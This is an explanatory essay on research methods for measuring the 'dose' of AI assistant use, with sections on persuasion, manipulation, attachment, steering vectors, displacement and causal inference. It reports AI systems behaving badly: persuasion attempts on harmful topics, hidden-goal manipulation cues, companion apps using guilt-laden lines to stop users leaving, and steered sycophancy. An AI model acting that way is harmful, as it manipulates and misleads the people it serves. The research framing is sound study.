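The number of claims rises fourfold, and the number of inaccurate claims rises about sevenfold. Researchers studying whether people end up misinformed therefore need to count inaccurate claims separately.

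For attitude change, it may be enough to count the total number of claims, whether or not they are accurate. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. They also told one model to fabricate information, and this didn't increase persuasion. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether falsehoods persuade.

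### Counting attempts that fail

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval. It defines an attempt as content "with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing, or changing" someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. The eval instructs a model to argue for one of 600 statements, on topics ranging from harmless facts to mass murder. A second model plays a user who doubts the statement, and a third judges whether each reply is an attempt.

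The test doesn't require persuading a human, so the researchers could include topics that would be unethical in a trial with people. GPT-4o tried to persuade the simulated user on 59 of 100 plainly harmful topics, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. A test that measured only success could have missed these attempts if the simulated user had been hard to persuade.

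The results also show that instructing a model to persuade doesn't guarantee an attempt. Some models refused, while others, particularly Qwen3-32b, often replied without arguing for the statement. Over ten turns, attempts became less frequent as the conversations drifted. Two people assigned to the same persuasive model could therefore receive different numbers of attempts, especially if one has a longer conversation.

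### Do manipulative cues predict success?

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured attempts and success in the same conversations. The Google DeepMind team ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, investments and dietary supplements. About a third of participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Another third talked to a model with the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the rest read cards that favoured one side.

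The researchers counted eight cues, only in the policy conversations: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning another group, doubt about the person's surroundings, doubt about their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% from the other model. The table shows the odds of each outcome relative to reading the cards, where 1 means no difference.

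| Outcome in the policy studies | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing belief | 1.46 | 1.39 |
| Changed sides | 2.10 | 1.83 |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 1.34 | 1.25 |
| Gave up part of a bonus as a donation | 1.25 | 1.25 |

In the conversations with cue counts, the model told to manipulate used cues in more than three times as many replies as the other model, but the two models' effects didn't differ significantly. In the finance and health studies, the model told to manipulate changed some beliefs more often. Without cue counts for those conversations, it's unclear whether the cues were responsible. The two models' effects on behaviour didn't differ significantly in any domain.

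However, the difference in dose was small. In a conversation of five replies, the minimum length, those rates amount to about 1.5 replies with cues compared with 0.4. The experiment therefore tested the effect of roughly one extra manipulative reply, and we can't infer from it what effect twenty would have.

People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs, while those who read messages that attacked other groups or cast doubt on their surroundings were more likely to. No cue was significantly associated with behaviour. These are correlations, and the model may use appeals to fear when someone is already resisting. Who the model is talking to clearly affects the count, since cues were more than twice as common when a second model played the participant.

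Cue frequency is still worth measuring. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs people by bypassing their reasoning, even when it fails. But on this evidence, cue frequency predicts belief change poorly, and there is no sign that it predicts behaviour.

### Advice, omissions and small pushes

If B asks whether to call his ex-partner, almost any useful answer will affect what he intends to do. Under the definition from Kowal and colleagues, most advice is therefore a persuasion attempt. Excluding all requested advice would also be a mistake, because the conspiracy experiment suggests that a model can change minds by informing people. A researcher can record whether the user asked for the advice. "I'd wait until tomorrow" is requested advice because it answers B's question. If the assistant brings up the call again after he has moved on to discussing his rent, the researcher should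 count that separately as an unrequested push.

Persuasion by omission is harder to detect. Suppose there are five good reasons to call and five not to, and the assistant mentions one reason to call and four not to. Every statement is true, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong, and B may not notice what was left out. In the DeepMind policy studies, participants gave the models average scores of 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5 for being balanced and objective, although both had instructions to argue for one side.

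To measure an omission, a researcher needs a list of what the assistant could have said, preferably written before she reads the transcript. She could also compare the arguments that the model gives to people who lean toward opposite views, as Conlon and Schwardmann did for sycophancy. Neither method shows how balanced a reply should be. An assistant that gives B five reasons to have a lump examined and none to ignore it hasn't hidden anything he needs.

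Small pushes can add up even if no single conversation looks like persuasion. Suppose A's assistant mentions a new software library once a week, and each mention moves her 1 point towards switching. Suppose also that each effect fades steadily to 40% of its original size after a month, about the rate for GPT-4o in the Hackenburg follow-up. If the effects simply add up, her total shift levels off at about 5 points. A classifier that labels each conversation separately might record no persuasion attempts. The effects may not add up, though, since A could get annoyed or stop noticing the mentions. To detect such a pattern, researchers need to link each user's conversations, record the direction of each push, and measure the outcome more than once.

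### What coders can agree on

People can usually recognise an open attempt to argue for something controversial or harmful. Three researchers labelled a sample of replies for Kowal and colleagues, and the judging model matched their majority verdict 84% of the time. Agreement among the researchers, measured by kappa, was 0.76 for harmful topics, 0.74 for harmless opinions, 0.41 for controversial topics and 0.15 for harmless facts. When a model explains that a true statement is true, coders can't agree on whether it is persuading or just informing.

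Judging models also struggle with borderline manipulation. DeepMind's was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human labels on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases. When experts reviewed a few of these cases, their agreement was 0.15 with the model and −0.05 with laypeople, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An exaggerated warning and a fair one can use the same words, so a coder has to know how large the risk is to tell them apart.

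Ratings of strength are even less reliable. Kowal and colleagues prompted models to persuade at a strength from 1 to 100, and the judge identified the intended level about 2% of the time at best, compared with 1% for guessing. Part of the error may come from the writing models, because a model prompted to persuade at 62 may not write anything different from one prompted to persuade at 70. Until someone develops a better scale, coders should record whether a reply contains a persuasion attempt, which position it favors and how many checkable claims it contains, and leave its strength out of the dose.

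## Is the assistant's role in a person's life a dose or an effect?

Suppose that three months after his breakup, B talks to the assistant every night and calls it the only one who understands him. He is describing its role in his life, the last of the six candidate definitions of dose. That role could be the dose or its effect.

### Four meanings of "role"

Researchers use "role" and similar words for at least four things.

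| Meaning | What a researcher would ask | B after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Label | What is the assistant to you? | "A friend" |
| Reliance | What do you find hard to do without it? | He checks every difficult message with it |
| Attachment | How would you feel if it were gone? | He is upset whenever the service is down |
| Displacement | Who or what has it replaced? | He no longer phones his sister on Sundays |

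What a person calls an assistant, what she feels for it, and how much she relies on it don't have to go together. Person A calls her assistant a tool and feels nothing for it, but she can't get through a day's work without it, and it has replaced the colleague she used to ask about bugs. The product doesn't determine which label fits either. In research that Fabes and colleagues review, some users of companion chatbots were playing a game, some wanted to understand themselves better, and some felt a real bond.

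Attachment has the clearest definition, because psychologists have studied it in infants and couples for decades. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) applies the psychologists' four markers of attachment to chatbots. An attached person tries to stay close to the other party, is distressed by separation, goes to them for comfort, and gets enough security from them to take on the rest of life. Users of Replika, a companion app, felt closer to their AI than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship.

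All four markers describe the user, but relationship-seeking is a behavior of the model that a researcher can record without asking how anyone feels. De Freitas cites an audit of five companion apps, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" A coder can count such lines even if the user ignores them and closes the app.

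### Scales that mix cause and effect

Many questionnaires combine several of the four meanings in one score. The items in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) include a label (regarding the AI as an emotional companion), reliance (being deeply dependent on talking to it) and attachment (sadness and anxiety about losing the connection). One of the three parts of the 15-item AI Attachment Scale, "social substitution", is about turning to AI for company or support, according to *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025).

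Such a scale can work well as an outcome. Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2026) tested theirs in five studies with 1,259 people in *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence*, and report that scores were stable when people retook it. Using the score as the exposure is a problem. If a researcher finds that people with high scores see less of their friends, part of the finding may come from the scale's items about using AI for company.

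The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Suppose that time spent with an assistant and attachment to it are completely unrelated. A researcher puts both on the same scale, gives attachment a weight of w and time a weight of 1 − w, and adds them up as "intensity of use". The correlation between this score and attachment is then

w ÷ √[w² + (1 − w)²]

With equal weights, the score's correlation with attachment is 0.71, although time has no association with attachment. Even if attachment makes up only a fifth of the score, the correlation is 0.24, which is larger than most of the associations between use and well-being in earlier sections.

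Scales may also miss what people mean when they describe their own habits. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, participants who called themselves dependent on AI disagreed, on average, with the items on an AI dependence scale. A researcher using only the scale would have classified many of them as not dependent.

### The study of Character.AI users

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 US adults who use Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters. Of these, 237 also donated their conversations, 4,664 in all. The study identified companionship in three ways, which gave very different figures.

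| Evidence of companionship | How common it was |
|---|---|
| The person chose it from a list as their main use | 11.8% of people |
| The person described the chatbot as a friend, partner or similar | 51.0% of people |
| A classifier found it in the donated chats | 92.9% of donors had at least one such conversation |

People often want several things from a chatbot, so a question that allows only one answer will miss most of them. The classifier may overcount companionship, because a love scene between two fictional characters can look like companionship when the user is mainly writing a story. More companionship, by any of the three measures, went with lower well-being.

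They were less consistent about whether the amount of use mattered. Zhang and colleagues measured amount of use with a seven-item "intensity" scale, adapted from research on Facebook and listed in the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. Only one item asks for time per day. Another asks how many chatbots the person feels at ease talking to about private matters. The other five ask how far the person agrees with statements about routine, pride in using chatbots, feeling out of touch without them, and being sorry if they were no longer available. The last of these is about separation distress, one of the four markers of attachment.

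Zhang and colleagues knew of this criticism and tested a version that separated behaviour from attitude. The two parts correlated at 0.88, and separating them did not change the results. But the behaviour part still included the item about private matters, so the test doesn't show what time spent would have predicted by itself.

Among people who mainly used the chatbots for something other than companionship, well-being rose by 0.30 points for each unit of intensity. For those who mainly used them for companionship, the slope was 0.31 lower, or about −0.01. Zhang and colleagues correctly describe the negative association between companionship and well-being as stronger when use is more intense, but the gap widened because the other users reported higher well-being at higher intensity, while companionship users reported about the same well-being at every level. A pride item could help produce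 that pattern, since contented people may be more willing to tell others about their hobbies. Intensity did not significantly change the association for the other two measures of companionship.

Among people who chose companionship, well-being was about 0.30 points lower for each additional unit of willingness to disclose personal matters. But the most personal messages were often about distress or suicidal thoughts, so people may have disclosed more because they already felt worse. Because the survey took place at one point in time, it can't separate this explanation from the possibility that disclosure lowered well-being. People with fewer close friends and relatives were also more likely to choose companionship, which suggests that the assistant's role partly reflects how they lived before they used it.

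Another problem with the donated chats is that donors differed from other participants. They had used the platform for longer, disclosed more, were more often single and had lower well-being. According to the supplement's text, they also used chatbots more intensely, but its regression table shows the reverse. To correct for these differences, Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and adjusts the results for it. This method is most convincing when the model of donation includes a variable that affects donation but not well-being, such as a randomly varied payment. Theirs used only time on the platform, gender, age and relationship status, all of which also appear in the model of well-being. The correction therefore depends heavily on assumptions about unmeasured differences.

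### Setting the dose inside the model

A researcher can avoid much of this circularity by varying what the model does and treating the assistant's role in a person's life as an outcome. Hannah Rose Kirk of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute led the largest such experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, published in December 2025.

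A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A *steering vector* is another list of numbers, v, which the researchers add to the activations at one layer:

steered activation = ordinary activation + λ × v

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 the researchers add one copy of the vector, and at −1 they subtract one.

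To find v, Kirk and colleagues started with about 16,000 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was relationship-seeking and might contain jokes, emotion, claims of personal experience or interest in the bond with the user. The other was formal and distant. They trained v so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made formal, distant ones more likely. They applied the vector at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

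An ordinary instruction to "be warm" would have been simpler, but users can override it by asking, and an assigned dose is of little use if participants can change it. When simulated users asked for a change of style, such as talking like close friends, models given their personality by instruction moved 3.9 to 4.5 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, compared with less than 0.25 points for the steered model.

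Kirk and colleagues then checked the dose with 297 people, who rated and ranked conversations at seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5. The six rating scales included cold to warm, impersonal to personal, and tool to friend. Ratings rose linearly with λ, and the text remained about equally coherent. They kept five levels for the main trials (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1).

Equal steps in λ therefore produced roughly equal steps in how relationship-seeking the model seemed. But λ has no true zero, because the ordinary model, at λ = 0, is already somewhat friendly. If we multiplied λ by minutes, everyone who talked to the ordinary model would have a dose of zero. λ and time have to stay separate for this reason, and because anyone who talked to a colder model would have a dose that became more negative with every conversation.

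### The two trials

In the *repeated-exposure* trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the *single-exposure* trial, another 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Both trials randomly assigned three things:

- one of the five levels of λ
- emotional and personal topics, or debates about UK policy
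- a model with a memory of earlier conversations, or one without

The table shows the main results of the four-week trial. Each number is the average for the two relationship-seeking levels minus the average for the two relationship-avoiding levels.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was (0–100) | +7.4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the model (0–100) | +10.3 |
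| Reliance on the model (0–100) | +2.7 |
| Seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool (0–100) | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The dose-response curves for appeal and attachment were both highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at 1, where people may have found the displays of emotion and claims of human experience off-putting. Because the experiment tested only five levels, the true peak could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Comparing only the ordinary model with the most extreme one would have underestimated how much relationship-seeking can matter.

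Kirk and colleagues estimated where real products fall on this curve by having a language model score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median for 2025 corresponded to a λ of about 0.28, below the peak, and scores rose each year. If the curve holds for those products, a slightly friendlier version would increase attachment, but a much friendlier one might not.

The effects also changed over time. People rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Sadness at the end of the week increased over the month in every group, and more steeply with the relationship-seeking models, though most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

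The same level of λ had different effects on attachment in week one and week four. Researchers who rated the models after a single session would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the friendly ones and underestimated how sad they would be to stop using them. People's view of the model as a friend, by contrast, formed by the end of the first week and then stayed about the same.

Part of the 14.5-point shift towards "friend" may mean only that participants noticed they were talking to a friendlier model. The calibration study used a tool-to-friend scale as one of six checks that the vector worked, while the trial used a similar question to measure an outcome. The sadness and the wish for future companionship are better evidence of an effect on the person, since neither describes the model.

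Mental health showed no such shift. The confidence interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so it excludes all but very small average effects of relationship-seeking over a month. It doesn't rule out harm to a few vulnerable people, or effects from hours of daily use.

### What the trials leave open

Kirk and colleagues recruited separately for a one-conversation trial and a four-week trial, rather than randomly assigning people to one or the other. People who agree to talk to an AI every weekday may differ from people who agree to one session. At the end, participants could spend a few extra minutes saying goodbye to the model. The odds of doing so were twice as high in the four-week trial, where 44% did, but this could partly reflect who signed up.

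The trials also differed in when people reported on their health and their interest in AI companionship. People in the four-week trial reported right after their last conversation, while people in the single-exposure trial reported a month after their only one. A comparison between the trials therefore doesn't separate the effect of the number of conversations from the effect of the time since the last one.

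The effects of λ within each trial don't have this problem, because both trials assigned λ at random. Relationship-seeking raised interest in future companionship by 5.8 points after a month of conversations. A month after a single conversation, it made a difference of 1.3 points, which was not significant. Each estimate is valid for its own participants, but attributing the gap between the two estimates to repetition still requires assuming that the two groups were similar and that the timing didn't matter.

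The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. On a standard test, the rate of sycophantic answers rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. People may have felt understood because the model was friendly, because it agreed with them, or both. A trial that varied friendliness and agreement separately could distinguish their effects, but for now λ is a dose of several behaviours combined.

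The comparison in the table leaves out the ordinary model, so the 6-point rise in sadness is the difference between the warm and cold versions. All the results come from one open-weight model, much smaller than the systems most people use, in conversations of at most ten minutes a day. Researchers outside a company can't add a vector to a model if they don't have access to its internal activations.

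### Who or what the assistant replaces

Of the meanings of "role", displacement has the least to do with feelings, and it doesn't require companionship. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 ChatGPT users, 84.4% of whom used it most often for productivity. Only 3.2% of the conversations participants shared were about relationships or personal reflection. The researchers randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 services.

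Compared with the one-day group, people who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and reported more in-person contact with others, by 0.18. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. Such explanations appeared in only 7.7% of their answers about how their social lives had changed, so asking an AI instead of a person may explain only part of these differences. Others mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions.

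Zhao and colleagues also found that loneliness fell further among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but daily minutes of use made no difference. One possible reason is that habits of asking the AI instead of a person take months to form. Early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways, though, and participants estimated their own account age and daily use. The trial is also weaker because everyone knew which group they were in and because more of the two-week group completed the final survey (86%, compared with 74% of the one-day group).

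A researcher who used a label such as "tool" as the dose would classify nearly all of these people as unexposed to any social role, although their use seems to have left them with less company.

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) added conversations instead of removing them. They asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days. The full sample was 12,365 people, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Those asked to have the conversations ended up lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than those who carried on as usual, and they ate dinner alone more often.

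*Pre-Analysis Plan* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) is a good model for measuring displacement. It sets out two opposite predictions. If AI complements human company, people should eat fewer meals alone and meet friends or relatives more often. If AI substitutes for company, the reverse should happen. The researchers asked participants how many lunches and dinners they had eaten alone and how many times they had met friends or relatives in the past seven days. These questions don't mention AI, so a person's feelings about the chatbot can't enter the score directly. The researchers also asked about emotional and social uses of AI before the trial began, which separates the role AI already had in people's lives from what happened afterwards.

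These results can be consistent with the lack of any effect on social health in the steering-vector trial, because the trials made different comparisons. Everyone in the four-week steering-vector trial talked to an AI, so it measured the effect of a friendlier model, whereas the French trial compared personal AI conversations with people's usual lives. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) used a third comparison. It assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day on either a companion chatbot or word games, and after 21 days found no significant overall effect on their social health. Perhaps the word games also replaced whatever the chatbot replaced. The trial could also have been too small to detect a small effect.

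In the student trial by Li and colleagues described earlier, the chatbot eased loneliness less than a fellow student did. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot was also no more effective than a one-sentence journal entry.

Displacement can also be negative. De Freitas describes a six-week trial in which students with a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students without one. A researcher should therefore measure the change in human contact as well as minutes of use, and not assume that an hour with an AI takes an hour from other people. If someone gives up 60 minutes of AI use a day and spends 15 more minutes with friends, the rate of displacement is 0.25.

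### When to record role as a trait, a dose or an outcome

The role an assistant already has when a study begins is a baseline trait that can act as a confounder, an effect modifier or both. Researchers have to record it before the event they want to study. De Freitas reports that when Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, users who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health. But the descriptions and the signs of distress both came from Reddit posts, and someone in distress may describe a lost chatbot in more intimate terms than they would have a week earlier.

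The assistant's role is a dose only if someone other than the user sets it. Kirk and colleagues set how strongly the model sought a relationship, and Fréget and colleagues assigned a purpose by asking people to talk about personal matters. In an observational study, the nearest equivalent is the number of replies in which the assistant seeks a relationship, such as by claiming to have feelings or asking the user not to leave, coded without regard to how the user responds. Attachment or reliance that a classifier finds in the user's messages doesn't count as a dose.

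The feelings a user develops, what they call the assistant and what they give up for it are outcomes if they arise after the conversations begin. Most of what existing scales measure is therefore an outcome, including the "intensity" measure in the Character.AI study, except for its question about time.

In a long study, the same answer about the assistant's role can be an effect in one period and part of the dose in the next. For example, in the 12-month study mentioned earlier, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later when a single question measured emotional isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but not the reverse. Researchers running a long study therefore have to ask about role at the start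 of every period and analyse the answers with methods like the weighting described earlier for mood.

In a study of B's first night, the baseline is his occasional use of the assistant for recipes, the dose is the replies that claimed to care about him, and his description of the assistant as "the only one who understands me" is an outcome. If a study recruits him the following week, that description belongs in the baseline questionnaire.

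## Which doses can an experiment assign?

An experimenter can assign a chatbot's behaviour but not the whole conversation, because the participant helps to write it. Fresh and Shin, who study political behaviour at Duke University, show that randomisation therefore allows a fair comparison of the groups, but generally not of people who received different doses.

### The therapist and the troll

Fresh and Shin imagine a study of whether civil conversation changes people's attitudes to democratic institutions. The study randomly assigns each participant a civil or an uncivil chatbot. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll both get the uncivil one, which opens both conversations the same way. The therapist soon makes the exchange polite again, because chatbots tend to respond to calming language much as people do. The troll replies with an insult, and the conversation gets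 nastier.

Both people had the same assigned dose, but the troll's transcript contains far more incivility. The temperament that produced this difference probably also affects their views of democratic institutions.

This can be badly misleading. Suppose, for example, that incivility has no effect on trust in institutions and each chatbot talks to 100 therapists and 100 trolls.

| | Uncivil replies from the civil chatbot | Uncivil replies from the uncivil chatbot | Trust afterwards, with either chatbot |
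|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Trolls | 2 | 12 | 4 |

A researcher who compares the two chatbots finds average trust of 5.5 in both groups and correctly reports no effect. If she instead compares people within the uncivil group, she finds that those who received ten more uncivil replies have three points less trust. She would then report that each uncivil reply lowers trust by 0.3 points, which would be wrong even though her data came from a randomised trial.

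### From assignment to dose

Fresh and Shin use a separate symbol for each step between the coin toss and the outcome.

| Term | Symbol | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Z | The group that chance put the person in |
| Policy | π | The rule that turns the conversation so far into the chatbot's next message, including its instructions and settings |
| History | Hₜ | Everything both sides wrote before the chatbot's message at turn t |
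| Realised conversation | C | The whole transcript |
| Feature | D = f(C) | How uncivil the transcript is, according to a coder |
| The person's characteristics | U | Temperament, beliefs and habits of speech |
| Outcome | Y | Trust in institutions afterwards |

An experiment assigns the AI's policy, and the policy and the person together produce the conversation. The policy usually involves some randomness, so two therapists who typed exactly the same words could still get different replies.

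Each step raises a different causal question. The effect of assignment is the average of Y(z) − Y(z′), the difference between a person's outcome in one group and what it would have been in the other. A company choosing between two chatbots needs to know this effect. Someone with a theory about incivility wants to know the effect of D, which the experimenter influenced but didn't set.

Features can change from one turn to the next, so Fresh and Shin define a cumulative dose as

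E = g(D0, D1, ..., DT)

where D0 is the feature in the chatbot's opening message, DT is the feature in its last one, and g is any rule for combining them. The dosage effect is the average of Y(e) − Y(e′), which compares the same people at two doses.

The choice of g can reverse the order of two conversations. Suppose one has ten replies, six of which agree with the user in 20 words each, and the other has four replies, three of which agree in 60 words each.

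| Rule g | Longer conversation | Shorter conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Count of agreeing replies | 6 | 3 |
| Share of replies that agree | 60% | 75% |
| Sum of words spent agreeing | 120 | 180 |

None of the three rules accounts for the order of the replies or specifies the shape of the dose-response curve. Fresh and Shin give the example of empathy, which might increase trust up to a point and then start to seem forced.

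### Why the dose isn't random

Fresh and Shin set out four propositions about what goes wrong when researchers compare people by what happened in their conversations.

Suppose a researcher treats a single message as the dose and compares people who received an insult at turn five with people who didn't. The two groups also differ in what they wrote in turns one to four, because people who trolled in those turns were more likely to be insulted. The comparison therefore reflects the earlier messages as well as the insult.

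Fresh and Shin suspect that hidden traits could bias the comparison even between people with the same history. This seems too pessimistic for a text chatbot, because the model receives nothing about a user except the text. If two users' texts match word for word, only the randomness in the policy decides which of them gets the insult. In practice, long histories almost never match, so a researcher has to group them by some summary, such as low, medium or high civility, which omits some of the text the model received.

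Their second proposition is that features come in bundles. An uncivil message may also be more emotional, more personal or longer, so even a randomised experiment measures the effect of the whole bundle. Conlon and Schwardmann had this problem with their more sycophantic chatbot. Their change of instructions slanted its arguments further, but it also made the chatbot more agreeable and more flattering in all 30 tasks, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable. The randomised comparison shows the effect of the instructions, but not how much of it came from slant, agreeableness or flattery.

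The third proposition is that whole conversations have the same problem as single messages. The transcript is a treatment, but it is also evidence about the person who helped to write it, which led to the false result about therapists and trolls.

The fourth proposition is that a dose is confounded by whatever confounds the features it summarises. Counting, averaging or adding up uncivil turns doesn't separate incivility from the emotion that came with it. A more elaborate g can describe the exposure better without making it random.

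### Dividing one effect by another

Researchers can sometimes get from the effect of assignment to the effect of a dose by dividing. Suppose a trial compares an ordinary chatbot with a more agreeable one. The agreeable version raises the share of agreeing turns from 0.5 to 0.7. It also raises the outcome, people's confidence that they were in the right on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.1. Then

effect per unit of agreement = change in outcome ÷ change in dose = 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5

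One unit here is the difference between a chatbot that never agrees and one that always does. Nobody in the trial experienced a change that large, so it is safer to report 0.05 for every ten percentage points.

Statisticians call this an *instrumental variable* estimate, with the assignment as the instrument. It avoids the problem of the therapist and the troll because it compares only whole groups. But it requires the assignment to affect the outcome only through the share of agreeing turns, a condition called the *exclusion restriction*.

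That condition fails if agreement also lengthens the conversation. Suppose people stay for 30 replies with the agreeable chatbot and 20 with the ordinary one, and the ten extra replies raise confidence by 0.06 whatever they contain, because people have more time to rehearse their case. Agreement then accounts for only 0.04 of the 0.1, so its effect is 0.04 ÷ 0.2 = 0.2. The simple division gives 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5, which is two and a half times as large.

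Switching to a count doesn't solve this. The number of agreeing replies rises from 10 to 21, which gives about 0.009 per agreeing reply, but this figure still includes any effect of the longer conversation itself. Adjusting for length afterwards is risky too, because people who talk to an ordinary chatbot for 30 replies may differ from those who talk to a flattering one for that long. The researcher could instead end every conversation after 20 replies, or randomise agreement and length separately, using four groups, to estimate the effect of each.

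The division also requires *monotonicity*, meaning that the assignment doesn't raise the dose for some people and lower it for others. Some users dislike flattery and tell the chatbot to stop, so they may get less agreement from the agreeable version than they would have got from the ordinary one. Suppose the share rises by 0.3 for 80% of people and falls by 0.2 for the other 20%. The average rise is still 0.2. If the effect per unit is 0.75 for the majority and 2 for the minority, the outcome rises by

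0.8 × 0.3 × 0.75 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.1

These are the same results as before, and the researcher would again calculate 0.5, which is smaller than the effect on anyone in the trial.

### A tutor that students seldom asked

A large school trial shows how far the received dose can fall below the assigned one. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two years. Within each school, some grades were randomly assigned to spend their daily remedial maths sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying answers. The other grades kept their usual lessons, which in most schools included some practice software without an AI tutor.

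| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Time on the timetable | More than two hours a week |
| Practice on Khan Academy | 30 minutes a week |
| Conversations with Khanmigo | 1.7 a week |
| Days of practice on which the median student wrote to Khanmigo | 33% |
| Sessions with a mistake in which the median student wrote to it | 17% |
| Messages containing a mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |

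The last three rows come from the second year. 96% of students wrote to Khanmigo at least once, so almost everyone was exposed by the loosest definition. But 39% of their messages were just answers to its questions, and another 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Actual use fell short of the timetable partly because of cancelled sessions, testing and students who had improved enough to leave the remedial programme.

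Oreopoulos and Low found that being in an assigned grade raised maths scores by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year. They also report the effect for both years combined, in other units.

| Unit | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Assignment for a school year | 0.062 |
| A full year in the programme | 0.089 |
| One hour of practice | 0.0072 |

They stress that these are three versions of one comparison. Dividing by a smaller number makes the effect look larger, but its uncertainty grows in proportion, so the evidence is no stronger.

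The same division gives 0.040 standard deviations for each weekly conversation with Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low don't believe this figure, because the programme also gave students more practice at a suitable level. The exclusion restriction therefore fails, and dividing by a small number of conversations attributes the effect of the exercises to the tutor. Two comparisons support their explanation. The gains were about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. And among students who had the programme, those who mastered more skills improved more, while the number of conversations made no difference once the researchers accounted for skills. This last comparison could be confounded, because students chose how much to talk to the tutor.

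The trial therefore gives little evidence of how much a good conversation with Khanmigo would help. It does show the effect of providing the programme under real conditions, which is what a school district needs to know when deciding whether to buy it.

It also casts doubt on adding up doses over time. The programme was assigned to grades, so students could enter or leave it as they moved up a grade. Those who had it for the first time in the second year gained 0.219 standard deviations that year, compared with 0.093 for those who had it for the second year running. The analysis covers a small, selected group of students, and Oreopoulos and Low treat it as exploratory. But it rejects the assumption that the effects of the two years simply add up, which a cumulative dose requires.

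Assigning a larger dose may take more than a change of layout. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor's window open automatically, but students wrote to it no more often than before. Requiring students to use the tutor is a stronger approach. Oreopoulos and Low mention a companion experiment in the same district that randomised whether students had to use an AI tutor after making a mistake.

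Even then, increasing one exposure may reduce another. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes a trial with more than 6,000 students in that district. Students with AI support answered more accurately but worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, so assigning AI help also reduced how much they practiced.

### Getting closer to the dose

Fresh and Shin suggest moving the randomisation inside the conversation. At certain turns, the program chooses at random what kind of reply to give. When B describes ignoring his ex-partner's calls, for example, the reply might either support him or question him. The history up to that point can't bias the comparison, because the choice doesn't depend on it.

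This gives the effect of a reply at the turns where the researcher intervened, which may differ from its effect at other turns. An uncivil message may shock someone in a friendly conversation and go unnoticed in a hostile one. Suppose it lowers trust by 6 points in civil conversations, 2 in moderately civil ones and none in uncivil ones. If a study's conversations are 60% civil, 30% moderate and 10% uncivil, the average effect is 4.2 points. If another study's are 10% civil, 30% moderate and 60% uncivil, it is 1.2 points. The two studies would find different effects of incivility only because their participants differed.

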